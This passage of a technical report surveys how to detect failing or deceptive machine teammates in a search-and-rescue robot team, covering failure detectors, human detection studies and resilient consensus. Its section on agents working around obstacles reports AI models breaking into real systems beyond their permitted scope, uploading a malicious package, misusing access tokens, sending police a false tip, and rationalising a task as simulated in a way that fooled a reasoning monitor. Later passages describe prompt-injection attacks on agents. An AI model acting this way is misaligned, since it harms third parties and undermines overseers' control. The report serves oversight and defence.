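The running total detects a small, persistent wobble that no single comparison would reveal, but it also makes the delay before the alarm depend on when the failure starts. Suppose each comparison normally adds 0.1, the threshold is 4.5, and each comparison adds 0.6 instead when R1 dithers. If R1 starts dithering after 25 normal comparisons, the alarm comes after four more. If R1 dithers from the beginning, the alarm comes after eight. A long run without any failure will also set off the alarm, at the 46th comparison.

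Xu and colleagues' method, FAIL-Detect, avoids this by letting the threshold change during a run. It reduces recent camera images and robot readings, and in some versions the planned actions, to a single score for how unusual they are. In one version, the developers use data from successful runs to train a neural network to copy the output of another network, whose settings are random and fixed. The copying error is small on familiar data and large on unfamiliar data, so it serves as the score. Xu and colleagues' own version, which they found more accurate, learns to turn observations from successful runs into random noise with a known distribution. An observation gets a high score if the noise it turns into is very unlikely under that distribution.

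A robot can succeed in an unfamiliar situation. In tests on a real robot, Xu and colleagues replaced the white and grey towels of the training data with a green one, and in another task they crumpled the towel and put a spatula beside it. The robot usually, but not always, failed to fold the crumpled towel. A novelty alarm for R1 should therefore prompt the operator to check the camera feed before she stops the robot.

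SAFE (Gu et al., 2025) detects failures from the internal activity of vision-language-action models, which take a written instruction as well as images and can therefore attempt many tasks. A small network learns from successful and failed runs which patterns of activity accompany failure. The developers tested it on tasks that were not in its training data.

| Detector | Data needed | Robots and tasks | Reported result |
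|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel (Agia and colleagues) | Successful runs and a written description of the task | Mobile robots handling objects, simulated and real | Caught over 97% of failures |
| FAIL-Detect (Xu and colleagues) | Successful runs only | Simulated tasks such as the block and peg, and real towel-folding and spill-cleaning | About 76% balanced accuracy in simulation; faster and more accurate than Sentinel's consistency check |
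| SAFE (Gu and colleagues) | Successful and failed runs | Three vision-language-action models, simulated and real | Detected failures on tasks it had not trained on |

Sentinel's detection rate isn't directly comparable with balanced accuracy, which is the average of the detection rate and the share of good runs that raise no alarm. A detector that caught 97% of failures but also raised an alarm on 45% of good runs would have a balanced accuracy of 76%, so Sentinel's detection rate doesn't show that it is the better monitor.

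SAFE's need for failed runs is a practical drawback. Xu and colleagues mention an earlier method for which a robot had to collect about 2,000 runs, over about two hours, to learn to recognise failure. That is feasible for an arm at a bench that can reset its own task, but not for R1 when failure means falling down a staircase.

### Vision-language models as failure judges

The consistency check can't detect a robot that consistently does the wrong thing. To catch these failures, Sentinel uses a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images. The model receives a description of the task, the video so far, the time elapsed and the time limit. It reasons step by step and then answers "ok" or "failure". It needs no training on robot failures, whereas a project that Agia and colleagues cite trained such a model on around 100,000 human-labelled runs.

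Together, the two detectors caught 18% more failures than either alone. However, the judge, GPT-4o, took 14 seconds on average to reply, and in that time a robot moving at half a metre per second travels seven metres. Agia and colleagues argue that progress failures are rarely urgent, and they leave urgent failures to the consistency check. That division works for a misplaced object, but not for a robot driving steadily towards a hole in the floor. Newer models may answer faster, although the one Wen and colleagues tested on assembly videos was also slow.

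A judge can mistake a slow robot that has done half its task for a stuck one, so the prompt includes the time limit. The judge also receives only a selection of frames, so it can miss a brief slip between two of them. Its answers can also vary. Larwood and colleagues recommend checking, for any AI component, whether it gives the same response to the same input and whether a small change to the input changes the response a lot. A designer can test a judge for both by submitting one clip of R1 ten times, then submitting it again with the frames shifted by half a second.

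Sentinel stops the robot if either of its detectors, the consistency check or the judge, raises an alarm, so their false alarms add up. Agia and colleagues prove a limit on false alarms for the consistency check but not for the judge.

### Setting a threshold from past runs

That limit comes from conformal prediction, a way of setting a threshold by ranking the scores of past runs. Suppose the team has recordings of 99 searches that went well. The team takes the highest score from each search, ranks these 99 scores from smallest to largest, and sets the alarm to go off above the 95th.

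If a new search also goes well and conditions haven't changed, its highest score is equally likely to land in any of 100 positions, from below all the old scores to above all of them. Five of those positions are above the 95th smallest old score, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% per run, however the scores are distributed. A shift of 40 runs would average at most two false alarms.

The 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 recordings the team might have collected. With any one set, the true rate will usually be between 2% and 9%, or roughly one to four false alarms per shift. With 999 recordings, the range narrows to between 4% and 6%. A stricter limit also needs more data. Nineteen good runs are enough for a 5% limit, but a 1% limit needs at least 99, with the alarm set above the highest score.

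Passing this test does not guarantee that the monitor will detect any failures. A monitor that produced random numbers would also pass, and it would flag about 5% of failed runs, the same rate as for good runs.

The guarantee also fails at a new site. If the 99 searches took place in a clean training building, dust and poor light will raise the scores of good searches in a real one. If 30 in every 100 good searches exceed the old threshold, the team will get 12 false alarms per shift instead of two. Recording 999 searches in the training building instead of 99 would not have helped. Scores can also fall, for example if R1 drives more slowly over rubble and its movements become smoother. There will then be fewer false alarms, but real failures may no longer reach the threshold. This is more dangerous because the operator is unlikely to complain about a monitor that raises too few alarms.

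The proper remedy is to collect good runs at the new site and redo the ranking with them, but a collapsed building rarely allows even 19 rehearsals. The operator can still check the threshold by counting harmless alarms. If the false-alarm rate were still 5%, eight or more in a 40-run shift would happen less than once in a thousand shifts, so after eight she should stop relying on the threshold. Until the team has new recordings, the physical model and the timer are safer guides, provided the team adjusts the timer for slower driving.

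### Newer detectors

Researchers have since worked on this weakness and on delay. *SAFECAST* (2026) builds on SAFE and studies whether using deliberately altered versions of a scene in both training and calibration makes failure detection more robust when conditions change. The idea is promising for R1 because a developer can add simulated dust to recordings from a clean building, but it will help only with changes that somebody thought to simulate.

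To measure delay, a researcher has to know when each failure began, but existing datasets mostly label a whole run as a success or a failure. With only those labels, a detector that raises an alarm in the first second of every failed run would appear very fast, even if the robot was still doing fine at that point. *FailureSpot* (2026) labels each run by hand, frame by frame, to mark when the robot first clearly departed from its task, for example by missing an object, getting stuck or moving aimlessly. It tests three vision-language-action policies and compares accuracy with the time of the alarm at different threshold settings.

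Other detectors are meant to warn before anything visibly goes wrong. *ReAP* (2026) predicts risk from the actions the robot is about to take, instead of recognising a failure in the picture. For a robot near a stairwell, early warning matters more than a few points of accuracy, because a camera can show a fall only once it has started. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses perturbations to estimate the uncertainty that comes from gaps in what a policy has learned. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) searches the record of a run for signals of failure.

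Most of this work uses robot arms that handle objects for a minute or two. Detection rates will probably be lower for a search robot, which runs for longer, moves through unmapped places, and often has no second camera pointed at it.

### When an agent works around the obstacle

All these detectors look for work that is going badly. Suppose the door to room 4 has jammed, and R1 reaches the room through a stretch of corridor that the operator closed because its ceiling is unsafe. R1 sends a good heat image on schedule, its parts are working, and its actions have had their expected effects. A monitor that checks only results would count the search as a success.

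The best evidence on this behaviour comes from software agents. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, examined four incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In each, a model had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target as part of a hacking exercise. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected, and it broke into real systems.

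In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that its environment was simulated, despite strong evidence that it was real. Anthropic then edited the record to make that evidence clearer and reran the model from the same point. The model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous.

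Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless, in that they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm, and that they had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It found no attempt at concealment. In this report's terms, the incidents are exceptions rather than deception, although Anthropic's study of Mythos 5's internal activity found weak evidence that some of the model's statements didn't match its internal state. Determining whether such statements are lies requires separate tests of intent.

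Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this behaviour. Monitors that read the models' reasoning afterwards caught the other main incidents but would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's argument that it was in a simulation led the monitor to the same conclusion. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw only the results of individual actions, without what had come before, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. A monitor for R1 should therefore assess R1's movements and actions before considering R1's explanation.

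Detection was also delayed. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records and found three incidents. The fourth, from January 2026, was in a set of records that the search had missed, and Anthropic found it only after identifying that set in August. Anthropic then scanned 481 million records. A lightweight filter for signs of internet access passed 9.2 million of them, about 2%, to Claude for review, and Claude found no further cases as severe.

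Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes milder cases. Models had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that was behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get round limits on a tool. Anthropic calls most of this "persistence", which it defines as working around a restriction "instead of stopping" (quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) retells one example, in which a model working on a statistics project took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying. The researcher would have received the right data and had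 no reason to suspect anything.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up and carry out example tasks on random web pages. On July 18, it came across a page about an unsolved murder and sent the police a false tip through the tip form, suggesting that it had seen somebody who matched a description. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered this on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police on October 7. The form had marked the tip as spam, so no detective acted on it. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone.

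The model had not clearly worked around a restriction either. Its instructions banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't ban submitting forms. Any list of forbidden actions will have gaps like this. R1's reference plan lists permitted actions instead, which avoids these gaps as long as R1 has to stop and ask about anything else.

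Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has since built tools that blocked all of the October cases in tests. That is a weak test, because the company already knew what those cases looked like. The models' underlying tendency has weakened but not disappeared. In a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

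A search team can look for the same pattern by flagging successes that should have been impossible. For example, if the map shows that the only permitted door to room 4 is jammed, a heat image of room 4 should raise an alarm, and the operator should ask R1 how it got in.

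## How well people notice a failing or deceptive machine teammate

The simplest monitoring plan is to rely on the operator to notice when something is odd. Unless she does, she won't know to ask R1 how it got into room 4. Experiments suggest that people notice a machine's visible breakdowns fairly often but frequently miss false reports that sound normal.

### Failures and an attack in one experiment

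The closest test to the search team's situation used a simulated reconnaissance aircraft. Cooke (2019) presented the results in the talk *Human-Autonomy Teaming: Can Autonomy Be a Good Team Player?* The study had 22 pairs of people, each with a navigator who planned the route and a photographer who photographed targets. Both exchanged text messages with a pilot they believed was an AI. The pilot was really an experimenter in another room, who followed a script and failed in set ways at set times. Each team flew ten 40-minute missions over two sessions, a week or two apart.

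Every mission after the first included two failures. An automation failure blanked part of the pilot's or photographer's display, so the team had to get the missing figures from a member whose screen still showed them. In an autonomy failure, the pilot itself made a mistake, such as asking the same question repeatedly, flying on before the photographer had taken the picture, or continuing to adjust its altitude for the wrong target.

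In the last ten minutes of the tenth mission, the researchers also simulated an attack on the pilot. The pilot flew into the wrong area but kept sending the messages its teammates would expect on a normal flight.

| Event | Times each team faced it | Share overcome |
|---|---|---|
| Automation failure | 9 | 65% |
| Autonomy failure | 9 | 64% |
| Attack with normal reports | 1 | 41% |

The 41% represents nine of 22 teams, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 61%. The comparison is also unfair to the teams, which had practised on both kinds of failure for eight missions but met the attack only once, without warning. The attack came in the hardest mission, which had about 20 targets instead of the usual 11 to 13. Teams had also become worse at overcoming autonomy failures as the missions went on, so in the tenth mission the gap between those failures and the attack may have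 been smaller than the table suggests. The researchers scored whether a team overcame the problem, so a team that noticed the attack but reacted too late would count as having failed.

Even so, it makes sense that the attack was harder to detect, because the hijacked pilot's messages showed no obvious fault, whereas a pilot that asks the same question four times is clearly malfunctioning. R1 would be equally hard to catch if it left the corridor and kept reporting "searching room 3".

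Trust in the pilot fell over time in both strong and weak teams. This probably offers little protection, because a person who distrusts the pilot in general still has no reason to question one particular report.

A later analysis of the same teams' messages compared how often strong and weak teams volunteered information, such as status updates or suggestions.

| Messages per minute that volunteered information | Strongest teams | Weakest teams |
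|---|---|---|
| No failure | 1.18 | 0.94 |
| Automation failure | 1.59 | 1.42 |
| Autonomy failure | 2.04 | 1.50 |

The strongest teams also doubled their rate of questions during autonomy failures. The total number of messages did not differ between strong and weak teams, so the best teams weren't simply talking more. However, the researchers ranked teams partly by how many failures they overcame. The analysis also did not cover the attack, so it can't show that volunteering information exposes a hijacked teammate. It could plausibly help, because if a photographer mentions a river that shouldn't be there, the navigator can compare that report with the map.

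A machine teammate that communicates little may discourage this habit. In an earlier experiment that Cooke also describes, ten teams had real software flying the aircraft. They gave fewer status updates than all-human teams and had to repeat more requests for information. Cooke concludes that one machine teammate can change how the whole team coordinates. If R1 rarely gives information without being asked, the operator and the rescuer may also tell each other less.

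### Advisers that start honest

R1 might work honestly for an hour before an attacker takes it over. In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) studied a similar change in an AI adviser. They had 25 teams of three students play 25 rounds of a trivia game. In each round, the players answered a question alone, saw the adviser's answer and discussed it. They then divided points among themselves and the adviser according to whose answer they trusted. The team scored the points it had given to whoever was right, and everyone learned the correct answer before the next round.

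The adviser was honest for the first ten rounds and right 75% of the time. In the other 15, it sometimes gave a wrong answer on purpose, choosing when to do so with a model of how the players' trust would respond. Musaffar and colleagues tested two versions of that model. The 13 teams facing the version that learned from data on earlier players scored significantly lower than in the honest rounds (p < 0.01, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a fall less than 1% of the time). Scores also fell in the 12 teams facing the version based on psychological theory, but chance could explain the drop (p = 0.12). Twelve teams may be too few to reveal a modest effect, so this result doesn't show that the second version was harmless.

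No team played all 25 rounds with an honest adviser, so tiredness could account for some of the fall in scores. But it wouldn't easily explain why scores fell significantly more with one version than with the other.

The players became suspicious and gave the adviser's answers fewer points as its mistakes accumulated, but Musaffar and colleagues conclude that this happened only after significant harm. The researchers also replayed the games to several language models, which had to divide the points themselves, and the attacks lowered those scores too. Those models are now old, and researchers have since tested a language-model detector on data from the experiment.

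The trivia players learned the truth after every round, an advantage the search team lacks. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this feedback matters. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the earlier conversations, a helpful model argued for the right answer and an unhelpful one for the wrong answer. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, while others never did.

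| | Persuaded by a helpful model | Persuaded by an unhelpful model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer shown each time | 67% | 21% |
| Correct answer never shown | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, people did not learn which models to trust. Jones and colleagues treat the two models as equally persuasive in that condition, so the difference between 38% and 48% doesn't mean that people preferred bad advice. The questions were hard enough that a separate group of students, choosing between two options, got only 47% right. Participants could therefore seldom tell from their own knowledge when the model was wrong. The operator is in much the same position when R1 describes a room she can't see.

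Trust earned earlier also carries over to later advice. In the first experiment, models that had been right four times in a row were about as persuasive when they then argued for a false answer as they were overall, though only 24 people saw this sequence. Participants also tended to rely on the models from the start, and relied on them less only when they saw evidence of mistakes. People may therefore believe a new robot before it has built a long record of honesty.

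Feedback in a search is slow and sparse. Suppose R1 reports one room in five falsely, and the drone rechecks one room in four at random. The rechecks will then expose a false report for only one room in 20. At four rooms per corridor, R1 would search five corridors on average before the team found its first false report.

### Deception that looks like incompetence

An operator who notices that a robot's report is false might still blame a dusty sensor rather than suspect deception. In a study by Rossi, Esposito and colleagues (2023), a robot helped people play a card game in which players turn over matching pairs. Its suggestions were honest for 20 participants, but for the other 17 it deliberately suggested the wrong card 20% of the time. The misled players rated the robot as less reliable, and people accepted fewer suggestions as the number of wrong ones grew. Not all the misled players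 realised that the robot had misled them on purpose, but Rossi and colleagues don't say how many did.

In a card game, this misunderstanding does little harm, because a player should ignore bad suggestions whether the robot is incompetent or dishonest. In the search, an operator who wrongly blames dust will have the sensor cleaned and send a hijacked R1 back to work with the same access to the shared map.

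A person may also feel that the work is going well while a robot is deceiving them. In the studies Esposito and colleagues reviewed, the effects of robot deception ranged from lost trust to better engagement and performance under some conditions. The rescuer's satisfaction with R1 is therefore not evidence that R1 is honest.

People did much worse when they delegated a whole job to a compromised software agent. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 participants realistic tasks to complete with an AI agent. The tasks came from nine scenarios in areas such as recruitment, healthcare and programming. In one scenario, a note hidden in a job applicant's CV biased the agent's hiring advice. In another, a malicious email made the agent steal data and delete the evidence. The participants didn't know the study was about security.

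Only 8.6% of participants perceived an attack, and 2.7% correctly identified one, although 75.3% had said they felt confident about spotting AI risks. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to delegation changing what people look for. People who have given an agent a job mainly want to know whether it has finished, whereas they may wonder whether an unexpected email is safe. Technical experts were often more susceptible, apparently because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its output.

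These percentages don't apply directly to robots. Participants worked on a screen, and the researchers designed the attacks to be stealthy, so the rates were low partly because there was little to see. The rescuer can look through a doorway, but the operator sees R1 mostly through its own reports, much like someone supervising a software agent.

### More people watching the same report

Adding a second person may help little if both people rely on R1's messages, because they will probably miss the same lies. If the operator and the rescuer each had a 41% chance of catching a false report, and their chances were independent, at least one of them would catch it 65% of the time. Without that independence, the real figure could be close to 41%.

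Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*, demonstrated this with a virtual-reality drone task. As the drone approached an object, participants had about two and a half seconds to decide whether it was a target. An AI marked the object red for a target or blue for a non-target, and participants knew the AI could be wrong. The researchers call the wrong marks deception, but the AI had no aim and gave no false explanations. The experiment therefore tests how bad advice affects people, rather than whether they can recognise an AI that means to mislead them.

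Seventeen people did the task alone, and the researchers later combined their answers into every possible group of two, four, six or eight, so there were no real teams either. The results below are for groups of eight in low light.

| Way of reaching a group decision | All trials | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 89.4% | 42.6% |
| Votes weighted by each person's stated confidence | 91.1% | 54.4% |
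| Brain signals only | 91.4% | 68.3% |
| Best individual in each group, on average | 91.0% | 82.6% |

The majority vote was correct 99.0% of the time when the AI was right, but less accurate than a coin toss when the AI was wrong. In those cases, groups of eight did slightly worse than pairs. Majority votes correct mistakes that differ from person to person, but here the AI pushed everyone towards the same one.

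The brain-signal method recorded brain activity through a cap of electrodes before each person pressed a button. For each participant, a program learned which patterns accompanied right and wrong answers. Baker and colleagues argue that the visual part of the brain still distinguished targets from non-targets when the person went along with the AI.

The 68.3% applies only to low-light trials with a wrong mark. Over all low-light trials, the method beat a majority vote by only two percentage points. The 11.7 million simulated group decisions all come from the same 17 people, so they add far less evidence than 11.7 million independent decisions would. It is also unclear from the description whether the researchers scored the program partly on trials it had trained on, which would inflate its accuracy. Nobody has yet tested the method on a live team. It would also need an electrode cap and training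 trials for each person, which seems impractical for a rescuer crawling through rubble.

The wrong marks affected the best individuals less than they affected the brain-signal method, but a team wouldn't know in advance whom to believe. A simpler safeguard is to have people make their judgements separately. The operator could decide what the drone's image of room 2 shows before seeing R1's report, and the rescuer could do the same with her helmet camera's image. They would then be less likely to make the same mistakes, because neither would have started from R1's answer.

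### Recognising that a teammate is a machine

The search team knows which of its members are robots, but a text message signed by the rescuer could come from a program that has taken over her radio account. People are also poor at noticing when a program is posing as a person. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) placed 905 participants in three-member groups that held ten-minute text discussions. Some groups had one or two AI members with ordinary first names, and nobody told the participants that their group might include an AI.

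When asked afterwards, participants labelled the teammate as AI in 30.8% of judgements about AI teammates and 27.6% of judgements about human teammates. These detection and false alarm rates are so close that the label gives almost no information about whether a teammate was AI. If half of all teammates were AI, only 53% of those labelled AI would be AI.

The AI members in the study had hidden identities but weren't trying to pass on false information. Even so, those that constantly challenged the others lowered psychological safety, the feeling that one can raise problems or admit mistakes without suffering for it. This could weaken human monitoring, since a rescuer who feels less safe speaking up may keep a doubt about R1 to herself.

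People seem to do far better once they know there is something to find. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of scams that begin as online friendships, 22 participants chatted with one human and one AI partner. Some briefly suspected the AI during the chats. After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 picked the right one, compared with about 11 expected from random guessing. The researchers attribute the result largely to hindsight, since participants could reinterpret odd moments they had earlier explained away. The participants' question was also easier than the operator's, because they knew that exactly one partner was an AI, while the operator doesn't know whether any of her robots is lying.

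### Warnings and training

A general warning that R1 may be compromised may not help. Li and colleagues found that security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent, because people took the warnings as a sign of transparency. They recommend warnings that interrupt the work and make the claim easy to check. For the search team, a permanent banner saying "robot reports may be inaccurate" would be a poor choice. It would be better to withhold the "safe to enter" button until the operator has looked at the drone's latest image of the room beside R1's report.

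The screen should interrupt the operator in this way only when somebody's safety depends on the report. If such interruptions are frequent, the operator will soon confirm them all without looking.

The evidence on training is encouraging but weak. Li and colleagues let people experience the attacks in their simulator, and over 90% of those who perceived the risks said they had become more cautious. These self-reports don't show that people would catch the next attack. Trainees might also become suspicious of everything, and challenging every report would catch the lies but leave the team little time to search.

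A better test of training would mix false reports with honest ones and ordinary faults, then compare detection and false alarm rates before and after. It should use attacks the trainees haven't practised on, since they could otherwise just memorise the signs. A US Army-funded project on compromised AI teammates, which began in September 2025, may produce more direct evidence.

Choosing naturally sceptical people may help a little. In Li and colleagues' study, participants who already had a "security mindset" perceived attacks at a 39.5% higher rate, but a relative increase of that size would raise 8.6% to only 12%. Jones and colleagues found that people who enjoy thinking hard about problems resisted persuasion best, and that flattery was the tactic most associated with successful persuasion. R1's messages should therefore leave out praise for the operator's decisions, because it gives her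 no information about the building and may make her less critical.

### What to leave to the operator

How much to leave to the operator depends on whether she is likely to see a sign of the problem during her normal work.

| What somebody has to notice | Can the team rely on the operator? | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| R1 repeats a question, stops or skips a room | Partly, since teams missed about a third of such failures | A progress timer |
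| R1's report conflicts with the drone's image | Only if she has to compare them | Both on one screen, with the image first |
| R1 sends normal reports from the wrong place | No | An automatic check against a position fix that R1 doesn't supply |
| R1's false reports are deliberate | No | Tests that give different results for a faulty robot and a lying one |

The operator is still useful when software has nothing to compare. She may realise that a voice R1 reported is coming from the rescuer's own radio, or that a room looks too tidy for the floor it is supposed to be on. She needs time to look, but if comparing a report with an image takes 20 seconds, she can check all eight of R1's and R2's rooms in less than three minutes of a 20-minute search. The team can spare that time if software handles the routine position checks.

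## Checking a machine teammate for deception

Software can compare R1's reported position with an independent one every few seconds, which leaves the operator free to look at images. But R1 could be where it claims to be and still lie about what it found there, so the team needs other checks. The simplest use sensors that R1 doesn't control. The rest require tasks with known answers, a record of the team's work, or access to the program that runs R1.

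### Evidence that R1 doesn't control

R2 and the drone can check R1's reports with their cameras, and R1's radio signal can confirm its position. Two receivers at known points can each measure the direction the signal comes from, and the two lines cross where R1 is. Concrete reflects radio waves, so the estimate may be rough indoors, but it can still show that R1 is on the wrong side of the building.

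Robots can also keep track of each other as they work. *HoLA Robots* (Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues, 2023) presents a defence against a hijacked robot that leaves its assigned path and reports that it hasn't. Each robot reports its own position and every teammate it sees. A central planner uses the assigned paths to predict which robots should pass each other and when, and raises an alarm if a robot fails to report a teammate it should have seen or reports one that shouldn't be there.

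The planner also limits how far ahead it announces the paths. A hijacked robot that knows everyone's route can tell whether a detour would go unseen, so the planner announces only as many steps as it can without giving the robot enough information to tell. Wardega and colleagues proved that, under this limit, an attacker who deviates only when certain of escaping notice would never deviate.

Bolder attackers take the risk, so the researchers simulated them on grids of 32 by 32 squares with up to 100 robots, each able to see only the squares next to it. With self-reports alone, the planner missed nearly every trip into a forbidden area. With both defences and 100 robots, it missed 22%. A separate test shows how much the short announcements matter:

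| Steps announced in advance | Attacks missed with self-reports only | Attacks missed with mutual sightings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 16% |
| More than 25 | About 94% | About 64% |

Neither R1 nor R2 needs the drone's timetable, so the operator should keep it out of the plan they receive.

The 22% would be much higher for the search team, because R1 and R2 work in separate corridors, whereas the 100 robots on the grid had only about eight free squares each and met constantly. The bold attacker succeeded in under 10% of runs when no robot went unseen for more than 15 steps, and in about 70% when the longest time unseen was 40 steps.

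A planner can work out how short the gaps between sightings need to be. *Distributed Online Task Assignment via Inexact ADMM for unplanned online tasks* (2025) defines a plan as secure if a hijacked robot can't visit any forbidden area between one scheduled sighting and the next. The closed store is 12 metres from the side door, so at half a metre per second R1 could get there and back in 48 seconds. Sightings at the side door would have to be less than 48 seconds apart. A drone that passes every five minutes leaves R1 time to drive 150 metres. Wardega and colleagues point out that fixed cameras can also provide the sightings. One camera at the side door would free the drone for its own search.

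Mutual sightings protect the team only if the robots report them honestly. Wardega and colleagues assume that hijacked robots can't coordinate. If one attacker controls two robots, one can falsely report seeing the other where the plan places it.

A false position may also be only slightly wrong, which makes it hard to distinguish from ordinary sensor error. *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* therefore combines position checks with evidence of whether each vehicle does its work. Its monitor scores each reported position using a model calibrated on real GPS spoofing data, and separately tracks whether the vehicle picks up its passengers or lets their requests expire. It labels each vehicle cooperative, suspect or adversarial, and the planner stops giving work to the adversarial ones. In simulations based on San Francisco taxi demand,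 the two kinds of evidence complemented each other. But the simulated attackers never carried out their assigned pickups, so the task evidence would not expose a hijacked R1 that searched its rooms properly.

A robot can pass all these comparisons if it stays in its permitted area and lies only about things that nobody else observes. It can also pass if it tells the truth but hides something, like the R1 with a secret microphone. The comparisons also miss some deceptive path planning, because a robot on a misleading but permitted route is where it claims to be.

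### Agreement when some robots are dishonest

If several robots have measured the same thing, the team can combine their reports using a rule that limits how much a liar can affect the result. The number of liars the team can tolerate depends on the network's connectivity, which is the smallest number of members whose loss would break up the network or leave only one member. *Characterizing Trust and Resilience in Distributed Consensus for Cyberphysical Systems* (2021) cites the classical result that honest members can always agree if and only if the dishonest ones number less than half the connectivity. R1, R2 and the drone, all in direct contact, have a connectivity of 2, so they can't tolerate any liars. If the operator's console and the rescuer's radio join the network, connectivity rises to 4 and the team can tolerate one.

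The best-known rule for robots is W-MSR (Weighted-Mean Subsequence Reduced), which discards extreme values before averaging. As *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (2025) describes it, the designer first chooses *F*, the number of liars to guard against. Each robot then discards the *F* largest values above its own and the *F* smallest values below its own. If there are fewer than *F* values on either side, it discards all the values on that side. It then averages the remaining values with its own. Suppose R2 measures a temperature of 20 degrees and its neighbours report 19, 21, 22 and 90. With *F* set to 1, R2 discards 19 and 90 and gets an average of 21. Without the rule, the average would be about 34.

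W-MSR offers no protection if there are more than *F* liars. It can also suppress true news, because if only one robot has seen a casualty, its report is an outlier. *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* (Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues, 2023) replaces averaging with accusations. In one of its examples, two of seven robots report false sightings of a target. Two honest robots each drive to one of the false locations, find nothing and accuse the robot that reported it. A third honest robot sees the real target and accuses both liars.

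The others can't tell who is lying in any one accusation, but at least one of the two must be. They pick out as many separate pairs of accuser and accused as they can, and ignore the observations of every robot in those pairs. In the example, they ignore both liars and two honest robots, and trust the remaining three. A large swarm has enough robots to ignore an honest one for each liar. But if R2 accuses R1, the search team would have to ignore both and rely on the drone alone.

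*Swarm Oracle* (Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested another rule on 12 small physical robots. The robots had to agree on the colour of a landmark using cheap cameras that often misread it. Each robot staked tokens on its report, and the group decided by stake-weighted majority once it had collected two thirds of the possible stake. A higher threshold would have let a third of the robots block every decision by staying silent, and a lower one would have let the same number outvote the honest robots that had reported so far. Robots on the losing side forfeited their stakes, so persistent liars lost influence.

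The 200 trials on real robots included 40 with four coordinated attackers, the most the rule is meant to tolerate. None ended in a false agreement, although attackers could cause delays by parking in front of the landmark. In 400 longer simulated trials, all with four attackers, the attackers gained control in five. With that many attackers, one honest robot's mistake can be enough to change the outcome of a vote.

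Evidence from the radio signal removes the fixed limit. In *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (Ballotta, Vékássy and colleagues, 2025), the receiving robot scores the physical signal of each message from 0 to 1 for how legitimate it looks. It subtracts 0.5 from each score, keeps a running total of the results and trusts the sender as long as the total is not negative. Scores of 0.7, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3 give totals of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1, so the receiver stops trusting the sender after the fourth message. Because early totals are unreliable, each robot at first relies more on its own starting value, then gradually gives its neighbours more weight. A slower shift makes the final agreement more accurate but delays it.

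Ballotta and colleagues prove that the honest robots will agree no matter how many others are dishonest, as long as the honest ones stay connected and the signals are right on average. They tested this only in numerical simulations of vehicle convoys. A concrete wall that distorts R1's signal the same way every time would violate the second condition.

| Rule | Dishonest robots it tolerates | Main requirement | Who would pass |
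|---|---|---|---|
| W-MSR | *F*, chosen in advance | At least 2*F* + 1 neighbours per robot, and *F* + 1 honest robots that measure the fact directly | Any group larger than *F* |
| Accusations (Wardega and colleagues) | *F*, not chosen in advance | A network that stays connected after losing any *F* robots, and honest robots that never accuse wrongly | A liar that no honest robot catches |
| Staked votes (Pacheco and colleagues) | One third, or 4 of 12 | Enough robots able to check the same fact | A coordinated group of more than a third |
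| Radio evidence (Ballotta and colleagues) | No fixed limit | Connected honest robots and signals that are right on average | A hijacked robot whose signal looks normal |

A robot whose false reports stay close to the truth is hard to detect with any rule that looks for disagreement. Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, let robots vote each other out of a swarm that new robots could join. Each robot listed the teammates it suspected, and the swarm removed any robot named on at least half of the lists. The votes were stored in a blockchain, a shared record that no single robot can rewrite. In simulation, the swarm dealt well with robots that always reported the same wrong value. When the false reports were subtler, dishonest robots were harder to catch, the swarm removed more honest robots by mistake, and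 about a third of its members remained dishonest. Results improved when newcomers had to supply ten valid measurements, instead of one, before they could vote.

Small lies can also add up across a team. In *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy*, Imani and Lan (2026) argue that an attacker could time small, plausible distortions to coincide with handovers and changes of plan, so that the team stops working together even though no component has failed. R1 and R2 could each believe, for example, that the other has searched the room where their corridors meet. This is a position paper with no experiments, but it suggests that after each handover the operator can usefully ask both robots who has which room and compare the answers.

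### Bait tasks

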